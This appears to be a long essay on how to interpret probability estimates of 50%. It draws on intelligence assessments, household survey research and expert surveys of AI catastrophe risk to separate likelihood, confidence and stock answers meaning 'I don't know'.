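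People who are trying to persuade may leave this information out. In September 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction that served as a case for war. Van der Bles and colleagues report that an official review found no deliberate distortion, but did find that the original assessments' warnings about the limits of the intelligence were missing from the dossier or not clear enough. The government wanted a document to support its policy, while the intelligence committee tried to offer a dispassionate assessment. Irving did better by putting his disclaimer about precision right beside his 50%.

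### Obama's coin flip

In spring 2011, American intelligence agencies were trying to work out whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They had found it by following a man they believed had once been his courier. Much of the evidence was also consistent with other occupants, such as a drug dealer or some other rich recluse. The question came up in roughly 40 intelligence reviews and in several meetings between President Obama and his top officials.

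In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) reconstruct the debate from published accounts. At a meeting in March, the leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance that he was there at up to 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most people seemed to be at about 80%, but some were as low as 40% or 30%. The lowest figure came from a "Red Team", whose job was to question the evidence.

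Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion". According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, he concluded that the odds of finding bin Laden were about 50/50. Later he called it a 55/45 situation. He ordered the raid anyway, and bin Laden was there.

Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama's 50/50 was too low given what his advisers had told him. The average of the four estimates (40%, 60%, 80% and 95%) is about 69%. To get 50%, he would have had to give the Red Team's 40% about three quarters of the weight and divide the rest equally among the other three. Friedman said in a public radio interview that Obama had implicitly given the most weight to the least credible estimates (WUSF, 2014). He and Zeckhauser suggest that Obama was being cautious, or that he defaulted to fifty-fifty, as people often do with complicated questions.

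This criticism assumes that Obama meant 50% as a probability. *The Point Of Probabilities*, an essay on the economist John Kay's website, disputes that, citing his later remark that his advisers were offering "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". If he meant that nobody in the room knew, he wasn't averaging the estimates, and the criticism doesn't apply. He may also have wanted to end an argument about percentages and make clear that he would have to decide without knowing. His complaint fits this reading better than a careful estimate of 50%, although 55/45 is a strangely precise figure if he meant that he didn't know.

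Whatever Obama meant, his advisers had mixed up likelihood and confidence. According to one account, most of them put their "confidence level" at about 80%, and James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, also spoke of confidence in percentages. An official who says "I'm 80% confident" could mean that bin Laden is probably there or that her analysis is fairly solid. Obama couldn't tell from the spread of estimates how good the evidence was either. Morell said that they had all seen the same intelligence and differed because of past experience. His own experience with the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons had made him wary of building on partial information.

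Friedman and Zeckhauser would have given the president one likelihood, weighted by the credibility of each estimate, and a separate statement about what they call responsiveness, meaning how far the estimate might move within a set time. This is close to resilience, except that it counts only evidence that could arrive before the deadline. They imagine reports that all start from a 70% chance that bin Laden is in the compound. In one, analysts have used up every source, and in a month they are equally likely to be at 60%, 70% or 80%. In another, there is a 35% chance that within the month they will know he is there, a 15% chance that they will know he isn't, and a 50% chance that they will have learned nothing. The average is 70% either way:

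0.35 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7

A president who read the report in which no sources were left would gain little by waiting. With the other report, he might well wait a month, unless he thought bin Laden was about to notice the surveillance and leave.

The same distinction applies at 50%. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a decision maker who must choose now should treat "between 0 and 100 per cent" just like "50 per cent", a view that defenders of imprecise credences would reject. But in a footnote, Friedman and Zeckhauser add that the two differ for someone who can wait. The wide range conveys no information, so it makes sense to look for some, while the 50% could come from carefully weighing evidence that is unlikely to shift much.

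### Irving's claim in two parts

In the form that Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend, Irving's claim might read:

> The chances are about even, give or take 10 points, that AI systems smarter than humans will kill everyone. Confidence in this estimate is low because researchers still disagree about several basic questions. The estimate probably won't move much before it is too late to act on it, because nobody is likely to settle those questions in time.

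The 10-point margin comes from Kent. The American band of 45% to 55% seems too narrow for Irving, who says he isn't claiming precision. "Low" is an inference, since he gave no confidence level. As for a deadline, he told the interviewer Tom Reed that he expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years, so there may not be long for new evidence to arrive.

A reader who puts the risk at 5% might agree with everything in the longer version except the first sentence, and could then ask Irving why those unsettled questions leave him at 50% rather than 5%. Readers also learn that Irving sees little point in waiting for better evidence. They could reasonably have concluded from "about 50%" alone that governments should fund a few years of research and then decide.

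Irving's call for a pause in AI development is left out because it needs its own argument. ODNI tells American intelligence analysts not to shape their assessments to support a particular policy. Irving is free to advocate one, but separating the policy from the estimate lets readers judge each on its merits. Someone could accept even odds of catastrophe and think a pause would fail, or put the risk at 5% and still want one.

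Mastrandrea and colleagues also recommend reporting the chances of both dying and surviving, because people react more strongly to a 10% chance of death than to a 90% chance of survival. At 50%, the two statements contain the same number. "There's about a 50% chance that AI doesn't kill us" gives the same probability as Irving's sentence, but it sounds almost reassuring.

Readers could misread the label "low confidence" as meaning that the catastrophe is unlikely, or that Irving doesn't really believe his estimate. According to the National Intelligence University, agencies have disagreed for years about what confidence levels measure, and analysts seem to choose "moderate" by default. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) likewise says that analysts and decision makers often struggle to define confidence. The reasons in the longer version are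 therefore more useful than the word "low", which Irving could drop without losing much.

### Sincere warnings

Someone who shouts "fire" wants people to leave the building, but she usually also believes there is a fire. Irving may likewise have written for TIME to alarm people and still have given the number he believes. His purpose explains why he spoke up, and why he stated the chance of death rather than the chance of survival. It explains the 50% only if he would have given a different number to people he wasn't trying to persuade.

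The CIA team leader's 95% shows how hard it can be to tell from outside whether a stated probability is sincere or strategic. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that it may have been a strategic attempt to push the president to act, since the team leader could expect others to give much lower estimates. But someone who had worked on the search for bin Laden might also have trusted the evidence more than anyone else did. Bin Laden's presence in the compound doesn't settle the question, because a person can exaggerate their confidence and still be right about what happened.

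The best evidence would be what the same person says to different audiences. Hinton usually quotes a lower figure than the one he has given as his own view, though partly out of respect for his colleagues' judgement. If Coxon is right that senior people at AI companies sound more frightened in private than in the media, public estimates may be understated as well as exaggerated. For example, a researcher who believes the chance is 80% might say 50% to sound reasonable.

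People's actions are weaker evidence. Reed's interview comes with an advertisement for jobs at Resolution, working with Irving on aligning superintelligence. Anyone who sincerely believed the odds of extinction were one in two, or one in ten, would also hire people to prevent it, so the advertisement is little evidence for the cynical view that frightening estimates are a way to recruit. Irving's work and his call for governments to slow down are good evidence that he thinks the risk is intolerable, but they would look much the same if his real credence were 10%.

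## How many answers of fifty carry information

Every two years, interviewers for the US Health and Retirement Study (HRS) ask thousands of Americans over 50 to estimate the chances of various events, such as living to 75 or a rise in the stock market. Many answer 50 percent, and since 2006 the interviewers have asked some of them what they meant. For the stock market question, they ask whether shares are about equally likely to rise or fall over the next year, "or are you just unsure about the chances?"

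### What people say they meant

In 2008, 3,399 people gave the stock market a 50% chance of rising, and 2,124 of them (62%) then said they were unsure, according to Gouret. *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data* (Hudomiet and Willis, 2012) puts the unsure share at about two thirds among people who gave themselves a 50% chance of living to 75.

*Stock Market Crash and Expectations of American Households* (Hudomiet, Kézdi and Willis, 2011) left unsure people out of its analysis, and the heap of answers at 50 disappeared. Gouret's counts give an idea of the change. Of the 12,628 people who gave a number, 27% said 50, but the share falls to 12% without the 2,124 who were unsure.

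The HRS figures are consistent with the idea that "fifty-fifty" is often a phrase for not knowing, but they can't show that people who say 50 are less sure than people who say 20 or 70. Interviewers put the follow-up only to people who said 50, and researchers then dropped those who were unsure. The same procedure applied to people who said 20 would have reduced the number of 20s.

Researchers asked members of the American Life Panel, another US survey, a similar follow-up question between 2008 and 2016. *Heterogeneity in households' stock market beliefs* (von Gaudecker and Wogrolly, 2020) reports that 47% of the explanations for answering 50 were "unsure". The panel members also gave the chance that the Dow Jones index would rise by at least 20% in a year and the chance that it would fall by at least 20%. Those who had said "unsure" also answered 50 to these questions about half the time.

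Someone who says 50 to all three questions has ruled out every change smaller than 20% in either direction. About 74% of yearly changes in the Dow between 1950 and 2016 were that small. Even people who had explained their 50 as "equally likely" answered 50 to the other two questions about a third of the time. Some of them had probably not thought about the chances either, and picked the explanation that sounded better.

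Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. Someone about to toss the mystery coin could truthfully say "unsure", and researchers would then discard a reasonable credence of 50%.

### Checking a fifty against the person's own range

Gouret's method doesn't rely on people explaining their answers. He used a telephone survey from 1999 to 2001 in which Americans imagined putting $1,000 into a stock fund. Interviewers first asked for the lowest and highest amounts the investment could be worth a year later. They then asked for the chance that it would be worth more than each of four amounts, which a computer chose using the average of those two answers.

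Suppose a woman says the lowest possible amount is $600 and the highest is $1,100. The first question she gets is about the chance of ending up with more than $500. If $600 is the lowest amount she thinks possible, she should say 100%. Gouret allows for people who use "lowest possible" loosely and accepts anything from 90% up. If she says 50%, her answer is at least 40 points too low, and he concludes that it contains no information.

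Of the 1,231 people Gouret could study, 236 answered 50 to the first question, and 150 of those answers (64%) failed the test. In a smaller sample of 979 people with more complete answers, 111 of 167 failed (66%). Both figures are minimums, because Gouret could judge an answer only if the amount in the question lay outside the person's own range. For example, if a woman with a range of $600 to $1,100 gives a 50% chance of ending up with more than $900, her answers are compatible.

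The 64% measures the share of 50s that Gouret could check. Every 50 he could check failed, because 50 is always at least 40 points from where it should be and his limit was no higher than 40 points. With a higher limit, no 50 would have failed. A different choice of amounts would also have changed the 64%.

Of the 878 people whose first amount lay outside their range, 17% said 50 even though it contradicted what they had just told the interviewer. Of the 353 whose first amount lay inside their range, where 50 could be a sensible answer, 24% said it. The contradiction therefore deterred surprisingly few people. If 17% of the second group also said 50 without thinking, about 60 of their 86 fifties were uninformative, and the uninformative share of all 50s rises from 64% to 89%. This is a rough extrapolation, because the computer didn't assign the amounts at random and people with wide ranges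 were more likely to get one inside them.

Some answers other than 50 also failed the test. In the larger sample, 50s made up 62% of the 240 failing answers, and in the smaller one 74%. Most of the others were round numbers such as 30 or 45. About 10% of answers at multiples of ten other than 0, 50 and 100 failed. A 50 is thus more suspect than a 30, but a survey that checks only the 50s will miss many of the failing answers. Gouret criticises the HRS for checking only the 50s.

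He also shows how the missed answers can affect an analysis. From the 1999 data, he calculated each person's expected return and how risky they thought the investment was. Among people whose answers he could check, differences in perceived risk explained 11% of the variation in expected returns. Leaving out the empty 50s raised this to 43%, and leaving out all the empty answers raised it to more than 60%. Part of the improvement is mechanical, because he calculated both quantities from the same answers he was sorting.

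### Exact, rounded or a range

The best evidence against treating 50 as a special sign of ignorance comes from a later HRS survey. In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019) analysed how 1,255 people without dementia answered the question "what is the percent chance that you will develop dementia sometime in the future?" Whatever number a person gave, the interviewer asked whether it was exact or they were rounding or approximating. People who were rounding could then give a more exact number or, if they were uncertain, a range.

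Nearly half of the respondents (46.5%) ended up giving a range, and the median range was 20 points wide. These people had imprecise credences, at least by their own account. But respondents who first answered 50 were no more likely to give a range than those who first answered with most other numbers.

| Type of answer | First said 0 | First said 50 | Gave any other first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
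| Exact number | 73% | 28% | 27% |
| Rounded, then gave one number | 8% | 24% | 13% |
| Range | 16% | 48% | 54% |
| Unclassified | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| Number of people | 206 | 233 | 816 |

The last column includes 78 people who volunteered a range before the interviewer offered one. Without them, the share who gave a range falls from 54% to about 49%, almost the same as for people who said 50. The ranges were also about as wide in both groups, with a median of 20 points. The widest tenth were at least 70 points wide for people who said 50 and at least 80 for the others.

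Few people in the survey gave a range of 0 to 100. If 50 had usually meant "I have no idea", many of those who answered 50 should have given that range. An earlier study that Hudomiet and Willis describe also found no strong link between round answers like 50 and wider ranges. About half of its participants called their answers exact, and the others gave ranges that averaged 18 points.

People's descriptions of their own answers may not be this reliable. The interviewers gave examples of ranges, including "between 30 and 40 percent" and "less than 20 percent", which are 10 and 20 points wide. About 60% of the ranges people gave had one of those widths. The interviewers also didn't offer "I had no idea" as an explanation for a number, so someone who had picked 50 for that reason had to call it exact or rounded, and the interviewers asked nothing further if she called it exact.

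Whether people called an answer "exact" also had little to do with what they knew. Of those who said they had a 0% chance of getting dementia, 73% called the figure exact. But medical studies that Giustinelli and colleagues cite put the lifetime risk for broadly comparable groups at roughly 14 to 37%. Someone who gives an exact zero may be very sure of herself or may dislike the question, but she doesn't have good evidence that her risk is zero.

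These zeros also fit poorly with Hudomiet and Willis's suggestion that a person has a distribution of possible probabilities in mind and reports its peak, or says 50 if it has no single peak. With the mystery coin, the distribution has no peak before any toss, so she says 50. After one head, it peaks at a coin that always lands heads, so she says 100, although her credence in another head should be only 67%. On this theory, 0, 50 and 100 are all signs of great uncertainty. The theory explains why survey answers cluster at all three numbers, but most people who gave a 0% chance of dementia didn't describe themselves as uncertain.

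The dementia survey also casts doubt on whether a single figure is usually the middle of a range. Among people who gave a number first and a range later, only 11% gave a number at the midpoint of their range, and 31% gave one outside it. So a person who says 50 and then gives a 20-point range needn't mean 40 to 60. The 78 people who gave a range first were more consistent, since over 90% then chose a number inside it. Jan Leike also gave a range first, so he is more like this smaller group.

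### Rounding and the pull of the middle

Some answers of 50 are approximate but still carry information. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) examines how the same people answered dozens of HRS questions between 2002 and 2014. About half of them gave finer answers near the ends of the scale, below 25 or above 75, than in the middle, while about 5% did the reverse. Someone in the first group might distinguish 2% from 5% but use only 40, 50 and 60 for anything near even odds.

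A person's 50 usually covers a wider range of beliefs than her 3. How wide depends on her rounding habits, which her other answers reveal. If she has used 35 or 45 for similar questions, her 50 probably means something like 47.5 to 52.5, a much narrower range than for someone who only ever says 0, 50 and 100. The researchers therefore replace each answer with an interval based on the person's other answers. Gouret's results suggest that these intervals may be too narrow, since some people who say 30 or 45 have no estimate at all.

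Rounding could account for many of the 50s in the HRS. *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions* applied a statistical model to four of the survey's questions and concluded that rounding could explain almost all the 50s on three of them. Kleinjans and van Soest (2014), in *Rounding, focal point answers and nonresponse to subjective probability questions*, covered six questions and found that stock answers explained more of the 50s on some of them. Correcting for rounding, stock answers and refusals made little difference to their estimates of what people believed. But as Gouret points out, Kleinjans and van Soest assumed that 50 was the only answer that could carry no information.

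Uncertainty can also distort answers other than 50. The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber proposed a model in which people who don't trust their own estimate mix it with a default:

stated answer = *λ* × own estimate + (1 − *λ*) × default

Here *λ* (lambda) is a weight between 0 and 1, and it is lower for people who are less sure of their estimate. For a question with two possible outcomes, the default is 50%. With *λ* at 0.7, someone whose own estimate is 10% says

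0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22

and someone whose own estimate is 90% says 78.

The dementia survey contains a pattern of this kind. Giustinelli and colleagues looked at people who had rounded their first answer and then gave a single, more considered number. Among those whose considered number was 0, first answers averaged between 10 and 20. If the average was 15 and the default is 50, *λ* is 0.7. At the upper end, first answers were lower than considered ones, and the two matched between 50 and 60.

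Random error could produce a similar pattern, because people who give an extreme number once tend to give a less extreme one another time. But if error were the only cause, the two answers should have matched near the group's average, which was about 34 for the considered numbers. They matched well above that, so a pull towards the middle of the scale probably played some part.

Like the pull towards the ignorance prior, this mixing seldom produces an answer of exactly 50, so the misleading answers are usually other numbers. Someone who believes the chance is 10% might say 22%, and nobody would think to ask a follow-up question.

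### People with no estimate until somebody asks

Interviewers could also ask whether a person had an estimate before the conversation. Andre, Chopra and colleagues (2026) did this with 3,017 Americans and 30 topics in *Do People Have Economic Expectations?*, a University of Copenhagen working paper. After each numerical answer, they asked whether the person had at least a rough expectation before the survey or had formed one only during it.

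The share who had already formed an expectation was about 60% for inflation, about half for the chance of a recession, 35% for economic growth and 30% for the US central bank's interest rate. More than a third of people who said a topic mattered a lot to them still had no expectation about it. Among German company managers, 81% reported an earlier expectation about inflation.

Andre and colleagues didn't single out answers of 50, and they stress that a person who works out an estimate on the spot may still know something relevant. But such estimates were easier to influence. In a British experiment, they mentioned a stock market return of either 2% or 20% in passing before asking people what return they expected. Mentioning 20% rather than 2% raised answers by 2.6 points among people who already had an expectation and by 4.9 points among those who didn't.

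The new estimates also faded sooner and were less closely linked to what people did. Americans without an earlier expectation about inflation moved further towards an expert's forecast, but more of that change had faded two or three days later. In another experiment, people chose how much of £10,000 to put into shares. The link between their expected return and their choice was about 80% stronger among those who had thought about returns before.

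These results suggest that answers of 50 vary in how much information they carry. A woman who first thinks about a recession when an interviewer calls, and says 50 after a few seconds, may mean that she finds one about as likely as not. If so, we learn something about her view at that moment, but not much about what she would have said the week before or what she will do with her savings.

### Why the results differ

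The share of 50s that look empty depends heavily on how researchers check them.

| Source and topic | Check | Result for answers of 50 | Did other answers get the same check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hudomiet and colleagues, shares | "equally likely" or "unsure" | 62% unsure in 2008, by Gouret's count | No |
| Hudomiet and Willis, living to 75 | "equally likely" or "unsure" | about two thirds unsure | No |
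| von Gaudecker and Wogrolly, shares | "equally likely" or "unsure" | 47% unsure | No |
| Gouret, shares | agreement with the person's own lowest and highest values | at least 64% or 66% empty, depending on the sample | Yes; they failed much less often |
| Giustinelli and colleagues, dementia | exact, rounded or a range | 48% gave a range | Yes; about the same share gave a range |
| Bruine de Bruin and Carman, living or dying within ten years | good estimate or "don't know" | more often "don't know" | Yes; less often "don't know" |

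The surveys conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. A person can be unsure about the chances and still be fairly confident that they lie between 40 and 60%. She would choose "unsure" over "equally likely" in an interview, and she would give a 20-point range in the dementia survey. The 62% and the 48% could describe many of the same people. But the first figure makes their answers of 50% seem worthless, while the second suggests that many of those answers are vague estimates.

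The answer 50 stood out from other numbers for Bruine de Bruin and Carman but not for Giustinelli and colleagues, most likely because the follow-up questions offered different options. Both studies put those questions to everyone, so the difference doesn't come from which respondents got a follow-up. Bruine de Bruin and Carman let people say that they didn't know the chances, whereas people who gave a number in Giustinelli and colleagues' dementia survey had to describe it as exact or rounded. If "fifty-fifty" often means "I don't know", a follow-up without that option would be bad at identifying the people who mean it.

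The order of the questions may also have mattered. Before the dementia question, people in that survey had answered one about nursing homes or care insurance, with the same follow-ups, so they had learned that the interviewer would ask about rounding and would accept a range. Some who would otherwise have said 50 without thinking may have given a range at once or taken more care over their first number. Respondents had no such practice before the HRS's stock market question.

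Gouret's evidence supports the idea that some answers of 50 are empty, because he compares people's answers with one another instead of asking them to explain themselves. But for most of the people he could check, his cutoff for calling an answer empty falls exactly at 50. If a woman says she can't end up with less than a certain amount, then gives a 60% chance of ending up with more than that, her answer is off by at least 30 points, yet he doesn't classify it as empty. The contrast between 50 and nearby answers therefore depends partly on where he set the cutoff.

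### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking a large group the same question and then giving everyone a follow-up. Half the group, chosen at random, would have to describe their answer as exact, rounded or a range. The other half would get the same options plus "I had no idea". If people say 50 to mean they don't know, those who said 50 should choose the extra option much more often than those who said 40 or 60. If they don't, an answer of 50 probably carries no less information than an answer of 40 or 60.

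Researchers could help distinguish rounding from a pull towards the middle by interviewing people again a few weeks later and asking for a careful answer to the nearest percentage point. People who had only rounded should mostly move from 50 to nearby numbers, such as 46 or 53. If people had mixed their own estimate with a default of 50, those who first said 22 should tend to move down and those who first said 78 should tend to move up.

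The strongest test is whether the answers predict who later develops dementia. The HRS follows the same people for years, so researchers will eventually know who in the dementia survey developed the disease. If the 50s contain information, people who said 50 should get dementia more often than those who said 20 and less often than those who said 80. If the 50s are empty, people who gave that answer should get dementia at close to the average rate for the whole group. This comparison would show how much information the answers carried even if people had misdescribed what they meant.

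## How AI researchers and forecasters use fifty percent

Most people in the household surveys answered questions about subjects they had never studied. Experts may have less need of "fifty-fifty", and Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2006) ran an early test of this during a bird flu scare. In October 2005, they surveyed 36 people who were about to attend a meeting on pandemic flu. Nineteen were medical experts, and 17 came from other fields, including technology. Everyone gave the probability that the H5N1 virus would start spreading efficiently between people within three years. "Efficiently" meant passing through at least two generations of infected people. The question therefore had both a clear event and a deadline, which many p(doom) questions lack.

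The medical experts' median was 15%, and the other experts' median was 60%. Most of the medical experts gave answers near 10%, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*, and a minority gave higher ones. Fischhoff (2006) reports in *Risk Communication for an Avian Flu Emergency* that one medical expert and five of the others answered "No idea."

These figures leave limited room for a blip at 50. At least half of the non-medical experts who gave a number must have said 60% or more, so their median can't have been four times as high just because people wrote 50 for "I don't know". Carnegie Mellon University's *U.S. Unlikely To Have Enough Vaccines To Stop Avian Flu Pandemic* (2006) reports that the same group's median was 15% for the United States having enough vaccine to stop a pandemic and 30% for its having enough antiviral drugs. If most of them had been using 50 as a stock answer,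 all three medians would have been 50. But five of them, nearly a third, said "No idea", and some of those five might well have written 50 if they'd had to give a percentage.

The technology experts' 60% was probably a different kind of mistake. Issues in Science and Technology suggests that they saw how worried the public health experts were and assumed the probability must be high. But a 10% chance was enough to worry the public health experts, because they expected the disease to kill about 15% of the people who caught it.

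The virus didn't start spreading efficiently in those three years. A forecaster who had said 15% gave this outcome an 85% chance, and one who had said 60% gave it 40%. The outcome therefore favours the lower forecast by 85 to 40, or about 2 to 1, which is weak evidence about who was the better forecaster.

### What AI experts say in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and other AI experts, along with members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts). The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a survey from May and June 2026. One question was about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Forecasters answered it for two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable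 assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. The table gives the median expert's answers.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The typical expert's estimate is thus far from 50%, even for the whole century and assuming rapid progress. The medians also change sensibly with the deadline, unlike most of the American teenagers' estimates of their own chance of dying. However, a median depends only on the middle of the list, so it could be 10% even if a fifth of the panel answered 50% every time.

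The same experts gave a median probability of 62% to a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Experts therefore give probabilities near 50%, but for events they consider much more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The expert median was 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. These round quarters suggest that the researchers supplied the probabilities and the respondents supplied the years. If so, the 50% was part of the question and can't be a respondent's way of saying "I don't know". Someone with no idea would have to show it differently, for example by naming years that are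 far apart.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the paper that introduced the panel, attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. Forecasters also read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predicted what share of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress. The Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then reworded it after readers objected. The figure is a predicted share of the panel, not a probability, so a forecaster who is certain that half the panel will choose rapid progress should answer 50%.

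Another recent survey defined catastrophe broadly, so its results seem more alarming. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a study of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which people can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe within five years if current trends continue. *New paper*, a forum post about the study, says that $100 billion in financial losses was enough to count as a catastrophe. A loss of that size is much closer to the event the panel put at 62% by 2050 than to the one it put at 1% by 2030.

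### How wording moved the 2023 answers

The best-known survey of AI researchers is an older one from 2023, in which AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Some critics thought that only a handful of them had answered the questions about extinction. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that two types of question mentioned extinction, and that 97% of participants answered one and 95% answered the other.

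For one type, each researcher gave a single probability. AI Impacts chose at random which of three versions they saw.

| What the researcher gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |

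Losing control of AI is only one of the ways that AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. AI Impacts assigned respondents to the three groups at random, so the groups should have held about the same beliefs. The difference probably came from the wording, perhaps because a specific route to disaster is easier to imagine.

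Medians and means don't show how many researchers answered exactly 50, but the means do limit it. If a share *s* of them said 50 or more, those answers alone contribute at least 50*s* to the mean. For the version with a mean of 16.2%,

50*s* ≤ 16.2

so *s* is at most 32%. The true share must be well below that unless nearly everybody else said zero. To find a blip, we'd also need to know whether 50 was more common than 40 and 60.

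In the other type of question, researchers assumed that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, and divided 100% between five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of "extremely bad". The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. A person who writes 50 because she has no idea is less likely to do so here, since she would still have to divide the other 50 between four outcomes. If some people answered the single-probability questions that way, we would expect similar medians and a lower mean here. But the questions also describe different events, so the result is suggestive but not proof.

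Wording also changed the dates by which the researchers thought AI had a 50% chance of reaching a milestone. They gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but even odds that all occupations could be fully automated only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. Shendruk quotes the survey paper's warning that there are signs these experts "are not accurate forecasters" across the range of questions. Knowing a lot about AI evidently doesn't keep a researcher's forecast from depending heavily on how the question is worded.

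### Five percent, or one in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduces the results of a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among experts on the subject and 0.38% among superforecasters. The medians for extinction from any cause were 6% and 1%. Shendruk reports that individual forecasts of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group.

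The Institute also asked 912 college graduates the questions. Their median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities, then answered by filling in X in "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

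| Format | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | 2% |
| "1 in X", after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for any cause fell by a factor of 750,000 and the one for AI by a factor of 600,000. The lower numbers are not good evidence of what people really believed. Taken literally, 1 in 30 million means that AI is a third as likely to kill everyone this century as a random newborn is to become president, and few participants can have had a reason to think that. More likely, many of them had no particular number in mind, knew that extinction was unlikely, and picked something that looked small on the scale they were given. That could be 2% on a percentage scale, or 1 in 30 million after a list that included lightning deaths.

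The Institute changed both the format and the examples, so the experiment can't show which change lowered the estimates. Researchers could test each change separately by giving some people the rare examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and giving others the "1 in X" format with everyday examples, such as rolling a five with a die. If the format alone lowered the estimates, only the second group's estimates should fall.

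The new format would probably change experts' estimates less than the public's. Many of the experts in the tournament had thought about extinction for years, and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages. But the effect on the public was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. If the new format lowered the experts' 3% by a factor of only 100, to 0.03%, it would be harder to cite their estimate as a reason to take the risk seriously.

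The "1 in X" format is a useful check on what somebody means by 50%. The Institute's list of comparisons included a coin flip, so a person who considers catastrophe as likely as heads can answer "1 in 2" without the format pushing them toward a different number. Someone who says "fifty-fifty" to mean that she doesn't know has to decide whether the likelihood of AI catastrophe is closest to that of a coin landing heads, a lightning strike or a person becoming president. Irving would presumably choose the coin, since he made that comparison himself.

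### Two groups that stayed apart

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the "concerned" group, all of them experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Lohn gives slightly different figures, 25% and 0.1%. In both accounts, the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of more than 150, and even the people chosen because they were worried put the chance well below 50%.

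The two groups looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most. Neither group moved much towards the other while they worked together. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about 1 point. These forecasts are therefore quite resilient to anything the groups expected to learn this decade. We'd expect improvised numbers to change more easily, although people can also be stubborn about numbers they have little basis for.

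The groups came much closer on the broader question of whether AI will have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The skeptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. So the skeptics seemed calmer partly because they expected the harm to come later or be less severe. But nobody knows much about the next thousand years, so part of this agreement may come from people's tendency to answer near the middle of the scale when they are unsure, rather than from similar views about AI.

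The AI forecasters in Tetlock's project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, also cover smaller losses, starting from a billion pounds or a thousand lives. They put the chance of the largest loss, a tenth of the world's population, at under 5% by 2050, close to the human experts' median of 5% assuming rapid progress. According to Harford, they put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by then at 8.5%. Agreement between the human and AI forecasts offers limited reassurance, because AI systems learn from what people have written, including their forecasts. Harford notes, though, that smaller losses will happen often enough for someone to check the forecasts, and that they may provide some evidence about the larger risks.

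### How fine a forecast can be

If a practised forecaster's 50% only meant "somewhere in the middle", rounding 44% or 56% to 50% would not make forecasts less accurate. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) tested such rounding on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a series of forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Participants had given numerical probabilities for events such as a candidate winning Russia's 2012 presidential election or North Korea detonating a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

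Friedman and colleagues made the forecasts coarser to match how officials usually talk, then compared their accuracy with the originals'. A phrase such as "we judge" means only that something is more likely than not, so it divides the scale into two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence make three bins when people use them to express likelihood, and the standard phrases used by American intelligence agencies make seven. A forecaster who can choose any whole percentage from 0 to 100 has 101 bins.

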